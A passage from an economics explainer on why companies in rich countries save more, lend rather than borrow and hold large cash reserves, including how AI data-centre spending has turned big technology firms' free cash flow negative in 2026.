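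Revisions to single quarters were larger. In June the financial account showed companies lending at an annual rate of $375 billion in the first quarter of 2025, but in September FRED showed them borrowing at an annual rate of $294 billion in that quarter.

One reason for the September changes is that the Federal Reserve had received tax statistics for 2024, which it used to correct its company figures from that year onwards. It still lacked tax statistics for 2025 and relied on a quarterly survey of companies instead, so the 2025 figures will probably change again.

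The next release of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* is due in December 2026. According to a preliminary notice, it will include BEA's latest annual revision of the national accounts and new estimates of depreciation from 2021, which will alter net saving. It will also generally lower the estimates of bonds that American companies have issued since 1995, partly because the old source included bonds of foreign companies. This change alone should reduce measured borrowing, which would raise net lending in the financial account and bring the two figures for 2025 closer together.

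## Why did companies keep more of their income?

In accounting terms, companies kept more mainly because a smaller share of what they produced went to workers, while dividends stayed near 10 per cent of value added. Chen and colleagues found that the labour share fell by 5.4 percentage points, from 61.2 per cent, between the early 1980s and 2009–2013. That equals almost two-thirds of the 8.5-point rise in the corporate saving rate over the same period.

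The rest must have come out of taxes, interest and smaller items. These were also roughly flat, so the figures do not quite add up, probably because the dividend data start only in 1990 and cover fewer countries. Dao and Maggi give more weight to lower interest bills in the nine rich countries they studied. They also found that company tax payments fell in most of these countries even though profits rose.

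An explanation of the rise in saving therefore has to cover both why profits grew and why companies did not pay the extra out.

### Why dividends did not follow profits

Chen and colleagues call dividends "sticky". They trace the idea to the economist John Lintner, who described in 1956 how managers try to keep dividends smooth from year to year. Investors tend to read a dividend cut as a sign of trouble, so managers avoid raising the dividend until they are confident that they can maintain it. Economists often write this as a rule of partial adjustment:

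change in dividend = speed × (target share × profit − last year's dividend)

Suppose a company aims to pay out half its profit as dividends, and each year closes 30 per cent of the gap between its current dividend and that target. If its profit jumps from 20 to 30 and stays there, its target dividend rises from 10 to 15. It pays 11.5 in the first year, about 12.6 in the second and 13.3 in the third. By the tenth year it pays almost 14.9.

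Under a rule like this, dividends lag profits by a few years. If profits keep growing, dividends should still rise a good deal over two decades, so smoothing alone is a weak explanation of why they stayed at about a tenth of value added.

Listed companies saved 81 cents of each extra dollar of operating surplus, so little of the increase went to other uses. Chen and colleagues allowed for differences between countries and industries, and got similar results when they gave larger companies more weight. The national accounts for the early 1980s show companies saving about 42 cents of each dollar that remained after wages (16.2 out of 38.8). If companies had also saved only 42 cents of each additional dollar, the 5.4-point fall in the labour share would have added 2.3 points to the saving rate, rather than the 4.4 points implied by saving 81 cents. The comparison is rough because the two figures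 cover different companies and the 81 cents is a correlation.

Some of those 81 cents still reached shareholders, because money spent on buybacks counts as corporate saving. According to the Cato Institute's *Corporate Reinvestment*, dividends in the United States averaged 14.4 per cent of operating income in 1971–1999 and 14 per cent in 2000–2017, while net buybacks rose from 4.8 to 18.3 per cent.

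Taxes give companies a reason to prefer buybacks to dividends, because governments have often taxed dividends more heavily than gains on shares. But a Philadelphia Fed paper quoted in Chicago magazine found that the tax burden on American dividends eased over 40 years, as income tax rates fell and tax-exempt institutions came to own more shares. Taken alone, that should have made companies more willing to pay dividends.

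### How cheaper capital could raise profits

To explain the higher profits, Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model of the world economy. Households own the companies, work for them and lend to them. The companies can borrow only up to a fixed multiple of their capital, and they pay a 2.8 per cent fee to issue new shares, so they often prefer to fund investment from their own saving. Chen and colleagues set the model up to match the early 1980s, then changed several conditions to their 2009–2013 values and compared the resulting economy with the data.

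The main link is the cost of capital, the amount a company must earn each year on its buildings and machines to cover wear, taxes and the returns that lenders and shareholders require. In the early 1980s version it is 15.3 per cent, so a machine costing 100 has to earn 15.3 a year. Interest accounts for 4.3 of this, depreciation for 7.4, and taxes and the difficulty of raising money for the other 3.6.

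After the changes, the cost of capital is about 3 points lower. The last column of the table gives the rise in the saving rate if all the changes happen except the one in that row.

| Change | Early 1980s | 2009–2013 | Rise in saving rate without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None left out | | | 8.1 |
| Real interest rate | 4.3% | 0.9% | −1.5 |
| Real interest rate and economic growth (2.3% to 0%) | | | 4.5 |
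| Company tax rate | 48% | 25% | 4.8 |
| Profit from markups, share of value added | 5% | 6.2% | 5.5 |
| Relative price of investment goods | 1.00 | 0.80 | 5.7 |
| Depreciation rate | 7.4% | 9.3% | 9.6 |

Lower interest rates matter most, although the −1.5 figure overstates their role because it combines the high interest rates of the 1980s with zero growth. Restoring both the old interest rate and the old growth rate still leaves a rise of 4.5 points. The company tax cut hardly changes the cost of capital and raises saving mostly by letting companies keep more of their profit. Markups, the margins companies charge above their costs, also raise saving mainly by increasing profits.

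Cheaper capital raises profits only if companies readily replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which capital per worker rises when capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. Suppose a company spends 60 on wages and 40 on capital, and capital then becomes 20 per cent cheaper:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in capital per worker | Wages as a share of costs |
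|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 32% | 58.7% |

When capital gets cheaper, a company whose elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one buys so much more capital that wages become a smaller share of its costs, while an elasticity below one raises the workers' share. Chen and colleagues used 1.25, so in their model the labour share falls and profits rise. Dividends barely respond, so companies save the difference.

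| Change, points of corporate value added | Data | Model, elasticity 1.25 | Model, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | +8.5 | +8.1 | +5.4 |
| Labour share | −5.4 | −5.4 | −0.8 |
| Dividends | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Investment | −0.6 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| Net lending | +9.1 | +6.2 | +6.5 |

The model's match on saving is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues raised the profit from markups by just enough to reproduce the observed fall in the labour share, adjusted transfers to companies so that taxes stayed flat, and set dividends by a rule they estimated from company accounts. Because wages, taxes and dividends in the model all stay close to their actual paths, saving could not differ much from its actual path either.

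The model's dividend rule also assumes part of what needs explaining, because it bases dividends on a company's sales and capital, not on its profit. If sales and capital both double, dividends rise by about 60 per cent, but if profit rises while sales and capital stay the same, dividends do not change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address why companies prefer to pay dividends when buybacks are taxed less. *Comment on the global rise of corporate saving* (Eisfeldt, 2017), which the *Journal of Monetary Economics* printed directly after their article, discusses dividend policy and capital structure, meaning a company's mix of debt and shares.

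Investment is a better test because Chen and colleagues did not adjust the model to match its change. Cheaper capital makes companies in the model invest 1.9 percentage points more of their value added, while actual companies invested slightly less. This difference accounts for most of the shortfall in the model's net lending, which rises about two-thirds as much as in the data.

### Do machines replace workers that easily?

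The elasticity of 1.25 comes from earlier work by Karabarbounis and Neiman, who compared countries and found that the labour share had fallen more where investment goods had become cheaper. Many other estimates are below one. *Factor Shares and the Rise in Corporate Net Lending* (Behringer, 2019) lists four such studies, published between 2004 and 2019.

If the elasticity is exactly one, the model still produces a 5.4-point rise in saving, but the labour share hardly falls. Cheaper capital would then explain why companies save more out of a given profit, but not why workers receive less. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the fall in the labour share by raising profit from markups from 5 to 13.4 per cent of value added. In the model, saving then rose by 13 points, far more than in reality, and dividends fell by 4 points, although actual dividends were stable.

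Behringer, an economist at the Macroeconomic Policy Institute in Düsseldorf, tested the cost-of-capital explanation on data for 40 mostly rich countries from 1990 to 2016. He found no sign that corporate saving rose when investment goods became cheaper. Net lending did rise, but this was because companies spent less on investment, as an elasticity below one implies. Company tax rates had no clear effect on net lending. Lower real interest rates went with more investment and so less net lending, whereas in the model they increase net lending. Adding all three measures to his equation barely improved its fit.

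Differences between countries also suggest that cheaper investment goods were not the main reason companies kept more of their income. The price of investment goods fell much more in the United States and Britain than in Germany and Japan, yet profits and saving rose more in Germany and Japan.

These results are not conclusive, since Behringer's regressions use annual data and the model compares two economies decades apart. A worldwide fall in interest rates is also hard to detect by comparing countries, because it affects all of them at once. Still, the evidence weakens the claim that cheaper capital was the main cause.

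The effect of growth on corporate saving is doubtful too. In the model, the slowdown in growth reduces corporate saving. But *Transitional Dynamics of the Saving Rate and Economic Growth* (2020), which uses Chen and colleagues' data, found that the corporate saving rate tended to grow more slowly when GDP per person grew faster.

### Market power and large firms

Companies with little competition can raise their prices without investing more, which would fit the flat investment figures better. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) describes the best-known version of this argument, in which sales have shifted to a few very efficient "superstar" firms that charge high markups and pay out little of their value added as wages. The paper also cites an estimate that markups rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016.

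Behringer favours market power as the explanation, although he lacked the data to test it directly. He found that an increase in the corporate profit share worth 1 per cent of GDP goes with about 0.6 per cent of GDP more corporate saving and 0.5 per cent more net lending, and has little effect on investment. This holds whether profits rise because of monopoly, weaker unions or new technology. The link between profits and saving is partly true by definition, since saving is profit minus dividends, so the useful finding is how much of an increase in profits companies keep.

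Estimates of markups vary widely. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) reports that the same approach can imply markups of 43 or 11 per cent. Many estimates rely on the "cost of goods sold" in company accounts, which has fallen relative to sales. Companies may be charging more above cost, or accountants may only be recording some costs under other headings. Leaving out any cost, including the cost of capital, makes the markup look larger.

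*The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) found no rise in American market power that would explain the fall in wages. Economic profit, which is what companies have left after paying wages and the cost of their capital, stayed at around 18 per cent of GDP while the labour share fell by 7 points, so most of labour's loss probably went to capital. This supports Chen and colleagues, but the capital share here is whatever is left after subtracting labour and profit, and it fluctuates a lot.

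The evidence on firm size is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that a company with twice the sales of another had a saving rate only about 0.02 points higher. Dao and Maggi, using listed companies in rich countries, found that average net lending rose by about 3.5 per cent of sales between 1995 and 2012, and attributed more than two-thirds of the rise to companies growing larger. But they mostly followed companies that appeared in the data for at least 18 of 20 years. Companies that survive that long usually grow, so the effect attributed to size may reflect other changes over the period. Dao and Maggi do not claim to have found the fundamental causes, and they ask why new competitors have not eroded such high profits.

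### Intangible capital and precaution

Software, patents and brands make poor collateral, because a bank can't easily seize and sell a half-finished research project. A company that relies on them has to fund more of its investment from past profits. Dao and Maggi found that companies began to retain more earnings one or two years before they increased their research spending, and the most profitable companies did so to a greater extent. They attributed about 40 per cent of the rise in net lending to research. (Their contributions add up to more than 100 per cent because other factors pulled the other way.)

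Companies' reliance on intangible capital may explain why the investment boom predicted by Chen and colleagues' model never happened. *How Stimulative are Low Real Interest Rates for Intangible Capital?* (2020) found that low interest rates encourage investment less when companies depend on intangible capital. Behringer also found that countries where intangibles made up more of investment had higher corporate saving and lower investment overall. But the link between profits and saving remained about as strong after he accounted for intangibles, so they seem to add to the effect of higher profits instead of replacing it.

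In the model in Li's *Fragile New Economy* (2025), companies build up savings to pay for intangibles and in effect lend those savings cheaply to banks and other financial firms. Those firms bid up asset prices, which encourages companies to create more assets and save more to do so. Interest rates fall as a result. Chen and colleagues treat the fall in interest rates as something that happens to companies. If Li is right, companies helped cause it, and the large effect of interest rates in Chen and colleagues' model does not identify an independent cause.

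Companies may also save as a precaution. Dao and Maggi describe a model by Armenter and Hnatkovska in which American companies build up financial assets so that they never have to give up a good investment for lack of money. The companies issue shares to pay for these assets, even though the tax system favours debt. Chen, Giroud and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Corporate Savings*, found that costly outside finance is not enough to produce realistic cash holdings. A company has little need for a reserve if its income rises just when it has good projects to spend it on, but it does need one when its income also varies randomly from year to year.

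Precaution explains why companies hold reserves better than it explains why they saved more each year for three decades. It could explain that rise only if their income had become steadily riskier, or outside finance steadily harder to get. The financial crisis of 2008 came too late to have started the trend, and Behringer found that swings in share prices, a common measure of uncertainty, affected investment but not saving.

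### What evidence would separate these explanations?

The explanations differ in what should have happened to investment, to the return on capital, and to saving in different places:

| Explanation | Return on capital | Physical investment | Where saving should rise most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper capital replaces workers | Falls | Rises | Countries where interest rates and equipment prices fell most |
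| Market power | Rises | Flat or falls | Industries where markups rose |
| Intangible capital | Seems to rise if intangibles are left out | Falls as companies switch to intangibles | Companies with little collateral |
| Precaution | No clear change | No clear change | Companies with the least predictable income |

Researchers disagree even about the return on capital. Crouzet, in a discussion of *Q: Risks, Rents or Growth?*, takes it as a fact that American returns have been stable or rising. But *Profit Puzzles* (2022) found that the profits of listed American companies have fallen relative to their capital, and even faster if capital is valued at market prices. Market prices include investors' guesses about future profits, so the faster fall reflects share prices as much as the companies' current returns.

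Crouzet also lists a higher risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets, as a possible reason investment stayed weak. Chen and colleagues used government bonds to measure the fall in interest rates. If the premium on shares rose at the same time, companies' cost of capital fell by less than 3 points, and the model overstates the effect of cheap finance.

Company accounts seldom show wages separately, so researchers cannot check directly whether the companies that bought the most equipment also cut the labour share the most. Records of wages, prices and spending on intangibles for the same companies would let researchers distinguish those that replaced workers with machines from those that only raised prices.

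Real interest rates rose sharply after 2021. If low rates were the main cause of high corporate saving, saving should have begun to fall as rates rose. Yet the gross saving rate of American nonfinancial corporations was less than a percentage point lower in 2025 than in 2018. According to ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, after-tax corporate profits rose by 113 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent. These figures count somewhat against the interest-rate explanation. But many companies had borrowed at low fixed rates before 2022, and Congress cut company taxes in 2017, so the effect of higher rates may not be visible yet.

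## Why did companies turn from borrowers into lenders, and is AI investment reversing it?

After 1980 companies saved a larger share of the value they produced but invested about the same share, so their net lending rose. Nonfinancial companies in rich countries had traditionally borrowed to help pay for their buildings and machines, but by the mid-2000s the corporate sectors of most of these countries were net lenders. A few American technology companies have recently done the opposite, spending more on data centres and other equipment than their businesses generate in cash.

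### Every surplus is somebody's deficit

Economists usually split a country into households, companies and government, and count the rest of the world as a fourth sector. Since nobody can lend unless somebody else borrows, the net lending of the four always adds up to zero:

households + companies + government + rest of the world = 0

The rest of the world's net lending equals the country's current account balance with the sign reversed, apart from small capital transfers. If a country earns 5 more abroad than it spends there, it lends 5 to foreigners, so the rest of the world's net lending is −5.

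When companies start to lend, at least one other sector has to borrow more or lend less. The table shows figures for three invented countries, in per cent of GDP.

| | Households | Companies | Government | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies borrow | +5 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Companies lend, foreigners borrow | +5 | +2 | −2 | −5 |
| Companies lend, government borrows | +1 | +2 | −6 | +3 |

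The sectors' net lending always sums to zero, so the sum can't show which sector moved first. If companies cancel orders for machines, the machine makers lay off workers, tax revenue falls, spending on unemployment benefits rises, and the government's deficit grows. Companies' net lending can also rise when the government borrows to send cheques to households, who spend the money in shops that keep the extra profit. In that case, no company has decided to invest less. Either sequence can produce a corporate surplus beside a government deficit.

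### How companies became lenders

Dao and Maggi studied nine countries, the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) plus South Korea and the Netherlands. They found that from the early 2000s, nonfinancial companies became net lenders in all of them except France and South Korea, though South Korean companies borrowed far less than before. For the G7 as a whole, the shift away from borrowing began in the early 1990s.

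Companies saved more almost everywhere, and their capital spending either fell or showed no trend. Saving rose most in Germany, Japan, Korea and the Netherlands, the four countries with large and lasting current account surpluses. Capital spending fell most sharply in Germany and Britain. The typical listed company's net lending rose in most size classes, not just among giant firms.

Companies accounted for most of the sudden jumps in countries' current account balances, including Germany's in the early 2000s, Korea's after the Asian financial crisis, America's in 2009 and Italy's in 2012. In the United States and Britain, the government borrowed more than companies and households together lent, so both countries kept borrowing from abroad. In the four surplus countries, government borrowing did not absorb the companies' funds, so the money went abroad. Households did not borrow more to offset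 companies' shift from borrowing to lending.

How much of the shift came from higher saving and how much from lower investment depends on the starting year. The IMF's *Awash with Cash*, a study from 2006, gives these changes for nonfinancial companies in the G7, in per cent of GDP:

| | Gross saving | Capital spending | Net lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2004 | +0.8 | −2.2 | +3.0 |
| Mid-1990s to 2004 | +1.0 | −0.9 | +1.9 |

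Lower capital spending explains about three-quarters of the rise in net lending when the rise is measured from 2000, and about half when it is measured from the mid-1990s. The year 2000 came at the end of a boom, so investment in almost any later year looks weak beside it.

Companies could spend less without buying fewer machines because equipment was getting cheaper. The IMF attributed about half of the G7's fall in capital spending to prices. American companies were also buying businesses abroad. Adding their net direct investment overseas to their capital spending at home brings the 2004 total back to about its late-1990s level. National accountants count buying a foreign factory as lending to the rest of the world, so some of these "lenders" were expanding in other countries.

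Inflation also makes the turnaround look larger than it was, because it held down the recorded saving of indebted companies in the 1980s. The IMF's correction for this removed the upward trend in the G7's corporate saving up to 2004 and cut the average borrowing of nonfinancial companies in the 1980s by about half. Even after the correction, these companies' net lending in 2003 and 2004 was the highest on record.

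### The surplus that was supposed to shrink

The IMF expected the surplus to decline over the following few years as investment picked up and low interest rates and tax cuts stopped boosting profits. It did not expect companies to borrow on the old scale again, because some causes of the surplus, such as cheaper equipment and expansion abroad, looked lasting.

Twelve years later, Dao and Maggi wrote that earlier research had generally predicted a substantial reversal once economies recovered from the financial crisis, and that this did not happen consistently across the rich countries. Their summary is a little unfair to the IMF, whose forecast was milder and came before the crisis. But those who treated corporate surpluses as a passing reaction to the excesses of the 1990s were wrong.

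Gruber and Kamin (2015), in *The Corporate Saving Glut in the Aftermath of the Global Financial Crisis*, tested whether weak economies could explain weak corporate investment. They used GDP growth, interest rates, profits and other factors to predict investment by G7 companies, then compared the predictions with actual investment. Investment fell during the crisis about as much as past experience would suggest. In many of the countries, however, it had already fallen below the prediction in the years before the crisis, so the recession cannot be the whole explanation.

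Gruber and Kamin also found that companies' total payments to investors, through dividends and buybacks, had been rising for about fifteen years. A company that cuts investment because it fears for its finances would normally hold on to its cash, so this counts against caution as the main cause. The evidence applies only to companies in total, since some may have been building reserves while others paid out more. Gruber and Kamin left the cause of the weak investment before 2008 for later research.

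### The AI build-out

Investment at the largest technology companies is no longer weak. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before it pays for buildings or equipment. Subtracting capital spending from operating cash flow gives free cash flow.

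Epoch AI fitted growth trends to quarterly figures from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23 per cent a year and capital spending by about 70 per cent. At those rates, capital spending as a share of operating cash flow rises by a factor of about 1.38 (1.70/1.23) each year. A group that spends 50 per cent of its cash flow on investment would spend 69 per cent a year later and 96 per cent after two years. For the five companies together, the trends imply that free cash flow reaches zero around the third quarter of 2026. Fitting the cash flow trend from a different starting point moves this date between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter.

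The companies have since reported their results. The table's free cash flow figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Oracle's figure, for the quarter that ended on 31 August, comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | −5.4 |
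| Amazon | 2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +18.6 |
| All five | Q3 2026 | −31.5 |

The forecast for the group was right, but Alphabet and Meta crossed earlier than their own trends implied. Alphabet had its first ever quarter of negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, according to UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade*. Its third-quarter free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion even without a $5.2 billion European fine. Alphabet also had to build up stocks of the AI chips it has begun selling to other companies.

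Over the first nine months of 2026, not just in one quarter, the five companies spent more on capital projects ($556.9 billion) than they took in from operations ($542.9 billion), Ehsan (2026) reported in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. That left a free cash flow deficit of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Their capital spending had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

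None of this means that the companies are short of income. Amazon's figures for the twelve months to September, from Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), show what has changed:

| Amazon, $ billion | Year to September 2025 | Year to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 130.7 | 168.3 | +37.6 |
| Capital spending | 115.9 | 210.7 | +94.8 |
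| Free cash flow | 14.8 | −42.4 | −57.2 |

Amazon's operating cash flow, a rough stand-in for saving here, rose by 29 per cent, and its operating margin in the third quarter was its highest ever. Its free cash flow turned negative only because capital spending rose by two and a half times as much as operating cash flow. Amazon might look like a struggling company to someone who checked only whether it was lending or borrowing.

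All five companies are still profitable, partly because of how accountants treat equipment. A company pays for a server upfront but deducts the cost from its profits over the server's life, which is generally six years at Alphabet. A server that costs 60, lasts six years and earns just enough to cover its depreciation adds 10 a year to gross saving and nothing to net saving. The build-out is therefore likely to keep gross saving high for years, even if the data centres earn very little.

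### From free cash flow to net lending

Free cash flow resembles net lending, but one difference is that companies calculate it before paying dividends. The five paid $37 billion in dividends over the nine months, so their deficit on something closer to the national accounts measure was about $51 billion.

Finance leases widen the gap further. Under a finance lease, a company gains the use of a building or machine for most of its life and pays over time. Epoch AI left these leases out because little cash changes hands at the start, but national accountants treat them as purchases funded by loans, so they lower net lending immediately. Data centres abroad have the opposite effect. When an American company builds one in Ireland, the spending lowers its free cash flow, but in the national accounts the investment belongs to Ireland and the parent company has acquired a foreign financial asset.

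Companies can also keep an investment out of their own figures. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta owns only 20 per cent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors are paying for the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings once they are ready.

The five have covered their deficit by paying shareholders less and raising money. Their buybacks fell from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). At the end of October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Oracle's debts have reached $125 billion, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).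 Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but it is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening its founder's control, according to Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026).

More borrowing seems likely. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. According to 王, the rating agency S&P expects the five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

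### Has the whole corporate sector turned?

For American nonfinancial corporations as a whole, the data up to March 2026 show no reversal. On net, these corporations borrowed $216 billion in 2022 and then lent $362 billion in 2023, $283 billion in 2024 and $263 billion in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Lending (+) or Borrowing (-)* (2026). These figures come from the capital account, but the financial account showed net borrowing in 2025.

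The sector borrowed $94 billion in the first quarter of 2026, down from $262 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The Federal Reserve does not seasonally adjust this series, so the fair comparison is with the same quarter a year earlier. Over the four quarters to March 2026, the sector lent about $431 billion, much more than in calendar 2025. Capital spending at the big technology companies was already growing fast by then.

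Most of the fall in their free cash flow came later, however. Fitzgerald's twelve-month total for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft dropped from $209.1 billion in September 2025 to $150.6 billion in June 2026 and $62.4 billion in September 2026. The full-year fall of nearly $147 billion is more than half of what the entire sector lent in 2025, so it could show up clearly in the national figures for the second half of 2026.

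It may not show up in full, because much of what the technology companies spend is revenue for other companies. Suppose a cloud company buys AI chips for 10 from an American chipmaker. The chipmaker pays 3 to a factory in Taiwan, 1 in wages and 1 in tax, and keeps 5 as profit.

| | Saving | Investment | Net lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Chipmaker | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Both companies | +5 | +10 | −5 |

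The Taiwanese factory, the chipmaker's workers and the government receive the other 5, so net lending across all sectors still adds up to zero. The cloud company's net lending has fallen by 10, but the corporate sector's has fallen by only 5. Corporate saving has risen because a company invested more.

In the 2000s, a high corporate saving rate came with weak investment and rising net lending, but in an AI investment boom the saving rate can be just as high while net lending falls. Something like this is probably happening now, given the surge in profits at chipmakers such as Nvidia, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

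## Why do companies hold so much cash?

When companies in the rich countries that Dao and Maggi studied saved more than they invested, the surplus went most consistently into very liquid assets, such as bank deposits and short-term debt securities. American nonfinancial companies held close to $4 trillion of cash and marketable securities by 2017, according to *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen, 2019). Economists usually count securities that a company can sell quickly as cash, and they measure cash holdings with the cash ratio, which is cash divided by total assets.

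### Cash without saving, and saving without cash

Leaving aside other financial assets, a company's cash changes like this over a year:

change in cash = saving + new borrowing + new shares issued − buybacks − investment

So cash and saving can move separately:

| | Saving | New borrowing | Buybacks | Investment | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows and keeps the money | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | +30 |
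| Saves and invests | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Saves and buys back shares | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Young companies often hold cash without saving. A biotechnology company that raises 200 from shareholders and loses 40 a year has plenty of cash, but its saving is negative. Dao and Maggi cite work by Graham and Leary that attributes the rise in average American cash ratios to health and technology companies going public with large cash balances, which came from investors rather than retained profit. A very large company can be in a similar position. Axios' *The great AI wealth transfer* (July 2026) reported a forecast that Amazon would end the year with over $100 billion in cash, despite its negative free cash flow.

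### A reserve for bad years

Companies hold cash partly as a precaution, which is also one reason they save. Suppose a company's projects cost 50 a year, and its operations bring in 60 in a good year and 20 in a bad one. A reserve of 30 lets it fund all its projects in a bad year. Without one, it would have to drop some of them or raise money when investors are least willing to provide it.

*Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (Bates, Kahle and Stulz, 2009) found that the average cash ratio of listed American industrial companies rose from 10.5 per cent in 1980 to 23.2 per cent in 2006. By then the average company had enough cash to pay off all its debts. The paper attributed the rise mainly to riskier cash flows, along with smaller inventories and more research.

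The average cash ratio gives a tiny company the same weight as a giant one. If nine small companies each have assets of 10 and cash of 5, and one large company has assets of 1,000 and cash of 100, the average ratio is 46 per cent, but the group as a whole holds only 13 per cent of its assets in cash. The average is therefore a better guide to typical companies than to where most of the cash is.

The financial crisis was a natural experiment because credit dried up in 2007 for reasons that had little to do with most companies' own prospects. In *Costly External Finance, Corporate Investment, and the Subprime Mortgage Credit Crisis* (2010), Duchin, Ozbas and Sensoy found that investment fell most at companies that had entered the crisis with little cash or a lot of short-term debt. This is good evidence that cash reserves are useful, but it does not show that companies had built them up to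 protect against a credit shortage.

### Research that banks will not lend against

Companies that depend on research need larger cash reserves because research makes poor collateral. A company that wants a factory costing 100 might borrow 60 against the building and need only 40 of its own. If it wants to spend 100 on research, a bank may lend nothing, so the company needs the full 100.

In *Rising Intangible Capital, Shrinking Debt Capacity, and the U.S. Corporate Savings Glut*, Falato, Kadyrzhanova and colleagues (2022) used a model to calculate that the shift towards intangible capital accounts for three-quarters of the upward trend in average cash ratios. An earlier working paper with the same title compared companies directly and found that intangible capital explained almost as much of the rise since the 1980s as all other factors together. The three-quarters figure may be too high,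 because the model assumes that lenders accept no intangible capital as collateral, whereas some lend against patents.

The larger difficulty is that companies that do extensive research may hold a lot of cash for tax reasons. Valuable patents make it easier to shift profits abroad, and until 2017 American tax law encouraged companies to leave those profits there.

### Profits left abroad

The United States used to tax the profits of foreign subsidiaries only when the parent company brought them home. A company that earned 100 in Ireland in 2008 paid 12.5 in tax there. Bringing the money home would have added about 22.5 in American tax, because the American rate was 35 per cent. The company could avoid that tax for as long as it left the money in Ireland.

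Foley, Hartzell and colleagues (2007) found in *Why Do Firms Hold So Much Cash?* that companies that would owe more tax on bringing foreign profits home held more cash, and held it in the subsidiaries where the tax would have been highest. Faulkender and colleagues then used a compulsory government survey of American multinationals to work out how much cash companies held in each country from 1998 to 2008. The multinationals' foreign cash grew 5.4-fold over that decade, while their domestic cash grew 1.9-fold, the cash of purely domestic companies 1.8-fold, and GDP 1.3-fold.

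The money collected in places where the companies did little business:

| Country, 2008 | Share of foreign cash | Share of foreign sales | Company tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 13.1% | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| Bermuda | 9.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 11.1% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Canada | 5.0% | 10.0% | 30.9% |

Faulkender and colleagues estimated that lower foreign tax rates explain 79 per cent of the rise in foreign cash relative to assets. They traced 92 per cent of the growth in foreign cash to companies that had intangible assets and sold a lot between their own subsidiaries, a combination that lets a company shift profit. Measures of risk and access to finance explained domestic cash fairly well but explained very little of foreign cash. Domestic cash also grew faster than the economy, so the paper's conclusion that the rise in total cash was almost entirely foreign is a little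 strong, but the tax motive clearly mattered a great deal for large multinationals.

### What happened when the tax fell

Congress has twice cut the tax on bringing foreign profits home. If companies left money abroad because of that tax, they should have brought it back when Congress cut it.

Congress first cut the tax on repatriated profits in 2004, when it passed a law letting companies bring foreign profits home for one year at about 5.25 per cent instead of 35. Tax records show that 843 companies repatriated $362 billion, of which $312 billion qualified for the low rate. Congress wanted them to spend the money on jobs and investment, and the rules barred them from using it for dividends, buybacks or executive pay. The rules were easy to get around. A company that was already planning a factory could pay for it with the repatriated money and spend its domestic cash on buybacks.

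Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes (2011), in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, found that each extra dollar repatriated during the 2004 US tax holiday was associated with almost a dollar more in payouts to shareholders, and with no increase in domestic investment, employment or research. To separate the effect of the holiday from companies' other plans, they compared companies according to how much they stood to gain from it. Faulkender and Petersen (2012), in *Investment and Capital Constraints*, found instead that payouts changed little. They also found that companies short of finance invested most of the money they repatriated, but these companies brought home only a minority of the total, and the other companies did not invest more.

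Both studies therefore suggest that companies had not been holding most of the repatriated money for American projects they couldn't otherwise afford. The holiday also did not end the build-up of cash abroad, perhaps because it gave companies a reason to wait for another holiday.

Some companies borrowed at home to avoid using their foreign cash. In 2013 Apple sold $17 billion of bonds to help pay its shareholders while holding about $145 billion in cash, most of it abroad. Borrowing left it with more cash and more debt than if it had used its foreign cash instead.

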